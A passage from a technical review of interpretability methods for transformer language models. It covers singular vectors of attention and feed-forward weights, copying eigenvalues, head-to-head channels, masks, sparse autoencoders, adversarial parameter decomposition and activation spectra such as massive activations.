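The high correlation for the last feed-forward layer is almost guaranteed, since only normalisation and the unembedding come after it. In the first layers, the feed-forward lists gave almost no information about the effect. The paper reports that all 182 matrices it examined passed its tests, but the steering test required a correlation of only 0.05 or a similarly small overlap between the top 20 tokens. That test also did not apply to the first six layers or to matrices that do not write to the stream.

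Manvi and Tajreen took the SVD of blocks of columns instead of whole matrices, and found that this gave directions carrying a larger share of the layer's output. However, their measure counts the same output more than once when directions overlap. The shares of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so eight of them can average at most 0.125. With the default settings, the whole-matrix SVD gives eight directions for an attention matrix, and in layer 6 they averaged 0.097, close to the maximum. The directions from the blocks averaged 0.346, which is possible only because they overlap.

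### Eigenvalues that detect copying

Some attention heads copy, meaning that they raise the logit of the token they attend to. We cannot identify these heads from their singular values. The matrices $I$ and $-I$, for example, have the same singular values, but a head that acted like $I$ would promote the tokens it attends to, and one that acted like $-I$ would suppress them.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed using eigenvalues in 2021. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, whose columns are the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model. The matrix

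$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

gives the direct effect of a head on the logits. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is the amount by which full attention to token $j$ raises the logit of token $i$. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. The copying score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. For GPT-2, $M$ has about 50,000 rows, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has only 64. In a model with one layer of 12 heads and no feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and appeared to copy.

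The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$, which are the effects of each token on its own logit. A positive sum therefore means that the head copies on average, and some tokens may be exceptions. For example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 3 and so a perfect copying score, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit.

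A more direct test is to run the model, decode what a head writes, and check whether the top token is the one the head attended to. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) report in *Talking Heads* that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small passes this test every time, while head 3 in layer 8 never does.

### Channels between attention heads

Merullo and colleagues used singular vectors to study how attention heads in different layers communicate. Their task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the main heads involved in GPT-2 Small. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice, inhibition heads pass this information on, and a mover head (9.9, meaning layer 9, head 9) then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

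A simple measure of communication between an earlier matrix $A$ and a later matrix $B$ is the composition score

$$C(A,B) = \frac{\|BA\|_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. Applied to whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful, and pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues instead scored each singular piece $\sigma u v^\top$ of the earlier head separately. The score then simplifies to $\|Bu\|/\|B\|_F$, so the singular value cancels out and only the direction matters. A random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream would score about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$.

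Some pieces were clear outliers. In inhibition head 8.6, one of the 64 pieces scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to the mover head. Interventions confirmed that such pieces affect the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring piece from a single inhibition head generally reduced this score by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3.

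In the inhibition heads, a component's singular value was a poor guide to its importance, so reading only the singular vectors with the largest singular values would miss the inhibition signal. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-connected component of each head, the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the component with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04.

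They also replaced the output of an inhibition head with a multiple of one output direction. A large multiple with one sign made the mover head avoid the first name, and a large multiple with the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. Random directions did not have this effect. The output direction therefore encodes a name's position, which a list of top tokens would not reveal.

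Copying the values of these channels from one prompt to a paired prompt removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' logits on average, but switched the model's preferred name in only 35% of cases. Directions found by a search that optimised directly for the switch switched it in 45.1%, so the singular directions come fairly close to the best result known for this kind of intervention.

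Three of these directions also affect how GPT-2 finds an item in a list. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then the same list reordered with one object missing, and had it name the missing object. Setting the value along each direction by hand raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three. This shows that the directions control which item the model selects, but it is not a usable improvement because the researchers chose the values using the position of the correct answer.

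The method has two important gaps. It found no clear channel between a head that marks the previous token and an induction head that uses those marks to continue repeated sequences, even though this connection is well established. It also cannot compute clean scores for query and key connections in models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Most current language models use these embeddings.

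Finding a connection in the weights also does not explain its purpose. The scores showed a strong, previously undescribed link from head 8.3 to the mover head. Merullo and colleagues suggested, based on the text head 8.3 attends to, that it marks words that could plausibly come next. When they tested this by adding the head's output direction to the stream, the mover head's attention changed only slightly and inconsistently.

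### Masks over singular directions

Instead of looking for connections between pairs of heads, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched for all the singular directions that GPT-2 Small needs for a task. They gave every singular piece of every attention and feed-forward matrix a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1, left the model's weights fixed, and chose the masks to minimise

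$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\|\, p_m\right) + \lambda \sum_k m_k.$$

Here $p$ and $p_m$ are the predictions of the original and masked models. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises differences between them, and the second penalises keeping many directions. In the OV and feed-forward matrices, a masked piece still receives an input, $m_k x + (1-m_k)x'$, where $x$ is the real activation and $x'$ is the activation from a similar prompt with a different answer.

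The model was tested on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and completing the second of two years so that it was later than the first.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70%, 79% | 0.77 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75%, 77% | 0.86 |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not reported | 0.33 |

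A KL divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model gives the original model's predictions about 19% less probability than the original does, as a geometric average. The pronoun masks preserve behaviour well, but on the year task the masked model apparently gave the same top answer as the original only a third of the time. Some of its other answers may still be correct, because many years are later than the first, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure.

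The masks identify the directions that carry the difference between the two prompts. The directions outside the mask still supply everything the prompts have in common, such as grammar and topic, so the small percentages do not mean that GPT-2 could run on a few directions. The learned masks worked better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection, but a stronger test of the SVD would be to learn masks in another basis, such as a random rotation of each head's 64 directions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also recovers mechanisms for the indirect-object task from GPT-2's weights, using learned components instead of singular vectors.

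A token list can be misleading because it describes what a direction would write but not when the model uses it. In the pronoun task, the first singular vector of head 7 in layer 11 has a large singular value of 22, and its top tokens are "herself", "Her" and "hers", but its mask value is almost zero. Its average activation was 0.755 when the answer was "he" and 0.774 when it was "she", so it pushes toward feminine words about equally in both cases. The first vector of head 9 in layer 10 has a similar token list and a singular value of only 9, but its activation changes from −0.27 for "he" to 0.65 for "she".

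To test causation, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of the pronoun directions with their averages for the opposite gender. The table gives the share of predictions that switched, with and without amplifying the change.

| Strength of the change | "he" to "she" | "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural) | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The intervention flips pronouns in both directions "with perfect accuracy", as the paper claims, only when the change is several times its natural size. At natural strength, these directions explain most of the preference for "he" but not the preference for "she", which must depend largely on other parts of the model. The researchers also added the change to the stream just before the final normalisation and unembedding. With enough amplification, almost any direction with "she" at one end of its list and "he" at the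 other would flip the answer there, so the results at natural strength are more informative.

Other interpretations in the paper depend on observed activations. In the QK matrix of head 9.6, for example, one direction gives names an average score of +3.5 and verbs −4.4, and another responds mostly to names. Both have substantial mask values, which suggests that the model uses them for the task. But the masks do not test whether the first direction is useful because it separates names from verbs.

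### Feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers are harder to analyse because they compute $W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x)$, with a nonlinear function $\phi$ between the two matrices. A singular direction of $W_{\text{in}}$ produces a pattern across many neurons, and $\phi$ changes each neuron's value separately, so a single input direction need not map to a single output direction.

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026), Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak divide these layers into detector–effector units. In each unit, a singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly the unit writes a paired output vector. They estimate each unit's direct contribution to a prediction. On GPT-2 models, their method identified the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods based on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to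 rewrite activations as combinations of a few interpretable directions.

The method is fast because it avoids that training, but its speed is not evidence that the units are meaningful. Its fidelity to the weights is not evidence either, since any exact factorisation of a matrix reproduces the matrix. The contribution scores are better evidence than token lists because they depend on how active a unit is for a given input. However, a direct contribution leaves out what later layers do with the unit's output. Deleting the unit and running the model would capture this.

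Another approach is to change the layer so that its weights can be analysed exactly. Researchers at the ICLR conference in 2025 used bilinear layers, which replace $\phi$ with multiplication. Each neuron computes $(w^\top x)(v^\top x)$ from two weight vectors $w$ and $v$. Any chosen output of the layer is a weighted sum of such products, so it equals $x^\top B x$ for some symmetric matrix $B$. If $B$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $q_i$, the output is

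$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2.$$

For a neuron that multiplies the two components of its input, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The neuron's output is large and positive when the components are similar, and large and negative when they are opposite. The formula is exact and covers both how the layer reads its input and how it writes its output.

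In image classifiers and small language models, a few eigenvectors often dominated and had recognisable meanings. Using the eigenvectors to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors, provided stronger evidence than inspecting them, because it tested a prediction about behaviour. But the exact analysis requires a model trained with bilinear layers, and widely used language models have other nonlinear functions in their feed-forward layers.

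### Image encoders and larger language models

Vocabulary projection needs a way to translate directions into words. CLIP provides one for images because its image and text encoders map matching pictures and captions to nearby vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) introduced SITH, which takes the SVD of each OV matrix in the image encoder and describes every singular vector with phrases from a fixed list. The analysis covered the last four layers of a model with 16 heads per layer and 64 singular directions per head, so it included 4,096 output directions.

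SITH builds its description of a singular vector step by step, because taking the phrases nearest to the vector can give an incomplete description. If the list has no entry for "a red apple", for example, the nearest phrase may be "red" or "apple" alone. SITH picks the phrase closest to the vector, subtracts the part that the phrase explains, and then picks another that matches the remainder. At each step it also favours phrases similar to those already chosen. It described one vector as a combination of "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet reds", and another as a set of phrases about winter.

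The method favours similar phrases, which partly explains why its descriptions are coherent. Gentile and colleagues therefore also measured how well the phrases reconstruct the original vector. Editing the model provided stronger evidence. They report that raising or lowering selected singular values, without retraining, reduced the model's reliance on misleading cues, suppressed unsafe content and improved classification. These results support the descriptions of the edited vectors, but they do not establish that most of the 4,096 directions have a clear meaning.

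*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the reading of singular vectors as token lists to models with up to 14 billion parameters. For a given input, it constructs a linear map that reproduces the model's output, then decodes the singular vectors of that map, rather than those of the weights, into tokens. The map reflects which parts of the model are active on that input, which cannot be determined from the weights alone. However, the map applies only to that input, and reading the decoded tokens does not test how changing a direction would affect the model.

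## When singular vectors match the features a model uses

Reading a model through the singular vectors of its weights assumes that those vectors are the directions in which the model represents its concepts. A small example shows why this can fail. Suppose a layer has two-dimensional inputs and three neurons, one for each of three concepts whose feature directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.87 \\ -0.5 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}.$$

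Each row is one feature direction. An input along the first direction produces values of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 in the three neurons, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the first neuron is active. The layer can therefore separate three concepts in two dimensions. Storing more feature directions than there are dimensions is called superposition.

The SVD of $W$ cannot recover the three directions. Singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so at most one can match a feature direction, and the other is then 30 degrees from each of the remaining two. There are also too few singular vectors, because the number of pieces in a matrix equals its rank, which is 2 here. In GPT-2 Small, an attention head has at most 64 pieces, however many concepts it responds to.

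A further problem is that both singular values of $W$ equal $\sqrt{1.5}$, and the SVD does not fix the singular vectors when singular values tie. If two pieces share the singular value $\sigma$, their sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_1 & u_2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \sigma & 0 \\ 0 & \sigma \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} v_1^\top \\ v_2^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle block is $\sigma$ times the identity, which equals $\sigma R R^\top$ for any rotation $R$. Grouping $R$ with the $u$ vectors and $R^\top$ with the $v$ vectors gives new singular vectors for the same matrix. If $u_1$ represented the past tense and $u_2$ represented French, an equally valid SVD would contain their sum and difference, each mixing the two concepts.

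Near-ties cause almost as much trouble, because a tiny change in the matrix can rotate the vectors a long way:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

have singular vectors 22.5 degrees apart. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same change would rotate them by only 0.6 degrees. When 64 singular values lie between 5 and 10, neighbours differ by 0.08 on average, so a little training noise could mix them. The plane or larger subspace that a group of near-tied vectors spans is much more stable than the vectors themselves.

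### A toy model in which they match

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, make the best case that singular vectors can match feature directions despite these problems. They built a small model in which both are visible, whereas nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model.

The toy model learns a feature direction $w_i$ for each concept. Each concept appears in a token with some probability and at a random strength $f_i$, and the token's vector is the sum $\sum_i f_i w_i$. In training, the model must reconstruct the strengths from this vector, which discourages overlap between feature directions. An attention head with QK matrix $\Omega$ must also respond to chosen pairs of concepts, one in the attending token and the other in the token it attends to.

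Without the head, 20 feature directions in 10 dimensions formed ten opposite pairs. When the head had to respond to one pair of concepts, $\Omega$ developed a single large singular value whose singular vectors matched the two feature directions. Those two directions also became perpendicular to all the others. In a larger model with 100 directions in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, and all 40 directions matched singular vectors.

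The matches formed one after another, starting with the pair that affected attention most. A singular vector first turned towards a feature direction, and the next feature direction then became perpendicular to it. The orthogonality problem therefore doesn't prevent matches in the toy model, because the feature directions themselves shift.

If those 40 directions are all perpendicular to one another and to the rest, only 10 dimensions remain for the other 60. In a real model, many heads also read from the same residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads with up to 64 pairs of directions each, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so the heads cannot all have their own perpendicular directions. Franco and colleagues studied only one head and leave open how multiple heads share the dimensions.

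They did test a head with too few dimensions, using 5 dimensions and up to 10 pairs of concepts. The strongest pairs each kept their own singular vector, while the weakest all shared the one with the smallest singular value. The head then confuses the pairs that share a vector, but most singular vectors still have one meaning. Alignment also held with rotary position embeddings, which had prevented Merullo and colleagues from computing clean scores for query and key connections.

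If two pairs had equal strength, their singular values would tie, and the SVD would identify only the plane containing both directions. Near-ties remain largely untested, because the experiments gave each pair a different strength, such as 24, 21, 18 and 15.

### The alignment theorem

For a head that responds to a single pair of concepts, Franco and colleagues derive the singular vectors exactly. Let $x_i$ be the feature directions in the attending tokens, $y_i$ those in the tokens they attend to, and $(x_1, y_1)$ the pair of interest. The Gram matrix

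$$\Gamma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

records how the directions $x_i$ are spread out, and $\Gamma_Y$ does the same for the $y_i$. According to the theorem, training leads to

$$\Omega = \alpha\left(\Gamma_X^{-1}x_1\right)\left(\Gamma_Y^{-1}y_1\right)^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors point along $\Gamma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Gamma_Y^{-1}y_1$. These are generally not the feature directions themselves.

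Suppose there are two feature directions, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$\Gamma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma_X^{-1}x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vector, scaled to length one, is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its cosine with $x_1$ is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees, and it is perpendicular to $x_2$. The head has learned to detect the first concept and ignore the second, but someone who decoded the vector into tokens would see the first concept mixed with the opposite of the second.

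Multiplying the singular vector by $\Gamma_X$ gives $(0.8, 0)$, which restores the right direction. In a language model, the Gram matrix $\Gamma_X$ is unknown because it depends on the feature directions. But the theorem assumes that every concept appears independently with the same probability $p$. The covariance of the token vectors is then $p(1-p)\Gamma_X$, so activations alone would be enough to make the correction. Real concepts differ in frequency and often occur together, so the covariance is at best a rough substitute for $\Gamma_X$.

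No correction is needed when the Gram matrix is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the feature directions are spread evenly. The three directions 120 degrees apart have a Gram matrix of 1.5 times the identity, so a head that detects one of those concepts would have a singular vector exactly along that concept's feature direction. Even with superposition, singular vectors can therefore match one of the three directions, but not all three at once.

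Ideally, $x_i^\top\Omega y_j$ would be 1 for the chosen pair and 0 for every other pair. This is usually impossible with more directions than dimensions, so Franco and colleagues define a target matrix that comes as close as possible in the least-squares sense. This target contains the inverse Gram matrices. They then prove that a head trained to reproduce the target's attention must learn the same matrix, because equal attention weights imply equal differences between scores, and tokens vary in enough directions for these differences to determine $\Omega$. The theorem therefore shows that training finds the target, but the form of the singular vectors comes from how the target was chosen.

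A second theorem bounds the angle between singular vectors and feature directions when the spread is slightly uneven. Unevenness here is the spectral norm of $\frac{D}{N}\Gamma_X - I$, for $N$ directions in $D$ dimensions. If both sets of directions are equally uneven, the bound is useful only when this norm is below about 0.11. For GPT-2, Franco and colleagues estimated values between 10 and 55, so the guarantee does not apply.

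They therefore made the toy model's feature directions as uneven as those in GPT-2. The average cosine between feature directions and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each score is the best of ten matches. Even for a random direction in ten dimensions, the best match among ten perpendicular vectors averages about 0.61. Multiplying the singular vectors by the Gram matrix improved the match considerably, as the first theorem predicts.

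### Sparse attention in language models

In real language models, Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. The SVD of $\Omega$ splits the score between an attending token $r$ and another token $s$ into one term per singular piece:

$$r^\top\Omega s = \sum_k (r^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top s).$$

If each piece matches one pair of concepts and the two tokens contain few of the pairs the head detects, only a few terms should be large. Franco and colleagues call this sparse attention decomposition. Attention depends on differences between scores, so they replaced $s$ with the vector of the attended token minus the average vector of the other tokens.

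They ran one indirect-object prompt through checkpoints of Pythia-160M and examined 12 heads that earlier research had linked to the task. By the end of training, 1 to 4 singular vectors were usually enough to account for a head's attention. The largest terms often came from singular vectors with small singular values, as in the inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues studied. GPT-2 gave similar results over 128 prompts, although some heads needed more terms.

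The count of 1 to 4 may be too low because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and negative terms can offset positive ones. For example, the terms 5, 4, −4 and −3 add up to 2, so the count would be one even though all four terms are large. A second measure avoids this problem by using the absolute values of the terms, and it also showed attention becoming sparser during training.

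To check whether the singular values alone could explain the sparsity, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. The sparsity disappeared, so it depends on how the singular vectors relate to the activations. But this control produces a different matrix, which no longer performs the head's function. A stricter control would keep $\Omega$ and split it into rank-one pieces differently. Without that comparison, the SVD might be only one of several decompositions that make attention look sparse.

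Sparse attention also does not establish that the singular vectors are feature directions. In the two-dimensional example, $\Omega$ has rank one, so a single term accounts for the whole score, yet its singular vector is 37 degrees from the feature direction. A singular vector could also represent something many concepts share, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge. The result is good evidence that these heads use only a few directions on this task, but identifying what those directions represent requires other evidence, such as interventions.

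### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders drop the requirement that directions be perpendicular, and they can learn more directions than there are dimensions. In a common version, the autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, called latents, and then reconstructs $x$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + c.$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k z_k$. The second term keeps most latents at zero, so each activation is reconstructed from a few columns of $W_d$, which are the candidate feature directions. If each activation contains only one concept, along one of the three directions from the opening example, three latents can represent the activations with only one active at a time. For GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream, Franco and colleagues used autoencoders with 24,576 directions as a stand-in for the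 true feature directions.

This freedom comes with a loss of accuracy. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth of the computation, so the reconstruction was missing part of what the model uses. Researchers must also choose the number of latents, and a larger autoencoder can split one broad concept into many narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting.

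Latents that look meaningful also don't prove that a model has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Autoencoder results therefore need a comparison with random weights, just as token lists from singular vectors do. Autoencoders also learn from activations without using the weights, so they can find directions that are common in the data but that the next layer doesn't use.

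### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights but choose the pieces by their effect on the model's output. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is a small remainder. As in the SVD, every part has rank one, but the parts need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of $W$.

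For every token, a separate network estimates each part's causal importance, a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by a mask value anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. A part with importance 1 must stay, while one with importance 0 may be removed wholly or partly. Training rewards parts for which:

- the model's predictions barely change, whether the mask values are random or chosen by an adversary to do as much damage as possible;
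- few parts are important for any one token, and each part is important for few tokens.

In the opening example, the method could choose one part for each row of $W$, giving three parts for a matrix of rank 2. For an input along the first feature direction, the second and third parts produce only negative numbers, which ReLU removes, so masking them in any combination doesn't change the output. Each concept therefore needs only one part. With singular vectors along the two axes, the first concept needs one singular component, but each of the others needs two. The SVD depends only on $W$, so it cannot account for the ReLU applied after the multiplication.

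Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts across 24 matrices, and about 10,000 remained in use. An average token needed 205 of them. In the second layer's attention, the query, key, value and output matrices used 15, 48, 226 and 97 parts, far fewer than their maximum rank of 768. The method can use more parts than a matrix's rank, but it did not do so for these matrices. Their parts differ from singular vectors in that they can overlap and the method selects them by their effect.

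The table shows how well the parts without the remainder $\Delta$ reproduce the model. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Parts in use | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important parts masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
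| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important parts therefore loses a lot, though the result is comparable to the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. The decomposition is also only partly robust to adversarial masks. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging ones and 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 when all the weight matrices are set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but these figures show that parts marked as unimportant can still matter a great deal in combination.

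The method did avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. But in transcoders, which are networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using sparse latents, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. The parts also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders with standard training, but this advantage disappeared when both methods used the same training objective.

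Some parts spread over several attention heads, which a separate SVD of each head cannot show. One query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens, and removing the query part greatly reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. Some parts, however, seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when the input pointed along $v_c$ and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Singular vectors can have the same problem.

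Adversarial masks also changed the explanation of individual predictions. For a sentence about a princess who lost her crown, six parts were enough to predict "her" with a probability of up to 0.969 under random masks, but the probability fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 parts. Ahmad and colleagues trained their masks over singular directions without an adversary, so the few directions they kept may also be an incomplete explanation.

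To test whether the parts allow precise edits, Bushnaq and colleagues changed one part's output so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a small correction to the same matrix had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. They chose this task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly to explain neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the year to December 2026, it shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team did so partly because monitoring models and investigating their misbehaviour increasingly require interpretability.

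### Individual neurons

Some researchers now argue that the original neurons are already good units of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. Changing the architecture of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, made at least 99% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main role, although that figure depends on how one treats weak activations and closely related roles.

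Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

If these findings hold widely, they weaken the objection from superposition, but they do not make singular vectors the right choice for feed-forward layers. Neurons require no decomposition, and Belrose and colleagues found that the token lists for neurons were more coherent than those for singular vectors. Query and key matrices have no equivalent of neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on their individual dimensions. For these matrices, the choice is still between singular vectors, which can be computed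 from the weights alone, and learned parts, which also require data and training.

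## The spectra of activations

The spectrum of a layer's activations, unlike that of its weights, depends on the input data as well as the network. It consists of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix $\frac{1}{n}X^\top X$, where the $n$ rows of $X$ are the layer's centred activations. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component.

The effective rank of activations usually comes from shares of variance:

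$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are proportional to the squared singular values, so this version gives lower numbers than the one based on the singular values themselves. For squared singular values of 45 and 5, it gives 1.38 instead of 1.75.

Another summary is the rate $\alpha$ at which the eigenvalues fall if they follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. Its estimate is minus the slope of a line fitted to $\ln\lambda_i$ against $\ln i$. In 1,000 dimensions, the effective rank is about 180 at $\alpha=1$ and about 5 at $\alpha=2$. This $\alpha$ differs from the tail exponent that researchers fit to weight spectra, because a larger value here means that fewer directions dominate.

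### Massive activations

A single coordinate can determine all these measures. Suppose 100 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, so the effective rank is 100. If one of them instead takes the value 3,000 on one token in every 1,000, its variance rises to about 9,000, which is 99% of the total, and the effective rank falls to 1.1. The other 99 coordinates vary as before, and later layers can still use them.

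Language models can have a few activation coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the largest activation in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. The huge values occurred in only two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or newline. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30.

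Setting these four values to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their averages left accuracy at 68.9%. Accuracy therefore depends on the values being large, but hardly at all on how they vary from one text to another.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how strongly one token can affect the spectrum. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Without subtracting the mean, the largest squared singular value of $X$ is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all unit vectors $v$. Choosing $v$ along $x_0$ gives

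$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + aR,$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with $x_0$. If $M$ is 100 times $R$, the top direction has at least 99% of the total, even if no other token points along it.

This explains the "compression valleys" found in earlier work, where the entropy of the activations drops sharply in the middle layers. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the normalised entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They interpret the middle layers as a phase of compressed computation, but the theorem allows all the other tokens to stay as varied as they were. Since changing a single token kept the entropy from falling, low entropy is probably a poor measure of how varied the other tokens are.

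*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the large values to one or two early feed-forward layers. For the affected tokens, such a layer's output in coordinate $k$ is approximately $h^\top S_k h$, where $h$ is the layer's input, as in a bilinear layer. In the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue of $S_k$ is far larger than the rest, and the top eigenvectors are nearly the same. A token that lines up with this shared direction therefore produces huge values in all of these coordinates. The first token does so reliably because it can attend only to itself, which makes attention act on it as a fixed linear map. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to one coordinate of the layer's input, whose index is fixed for each model.

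Massive activations aren't necessary for good performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. Normalising each block's output as well as its input reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. A variant that normalised queries and keys reduced the largest activation to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. So two models that predict text about equally well can have very different activation spectra.

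Massive activations can also cause numerical overflow, which is a practical reason to avoid them. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), those in Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and so produced infinite values.

### Comparing two networks

Spectra can also measure how similar two representations are. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations of two layers, possibly from different networks, for the same $n$ inputs. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed a method with two steps:

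1. Take the SVD of each matrix and keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance.
2. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the pairs of directions, one from each layer, whose values correlate most strongly across the inputs.

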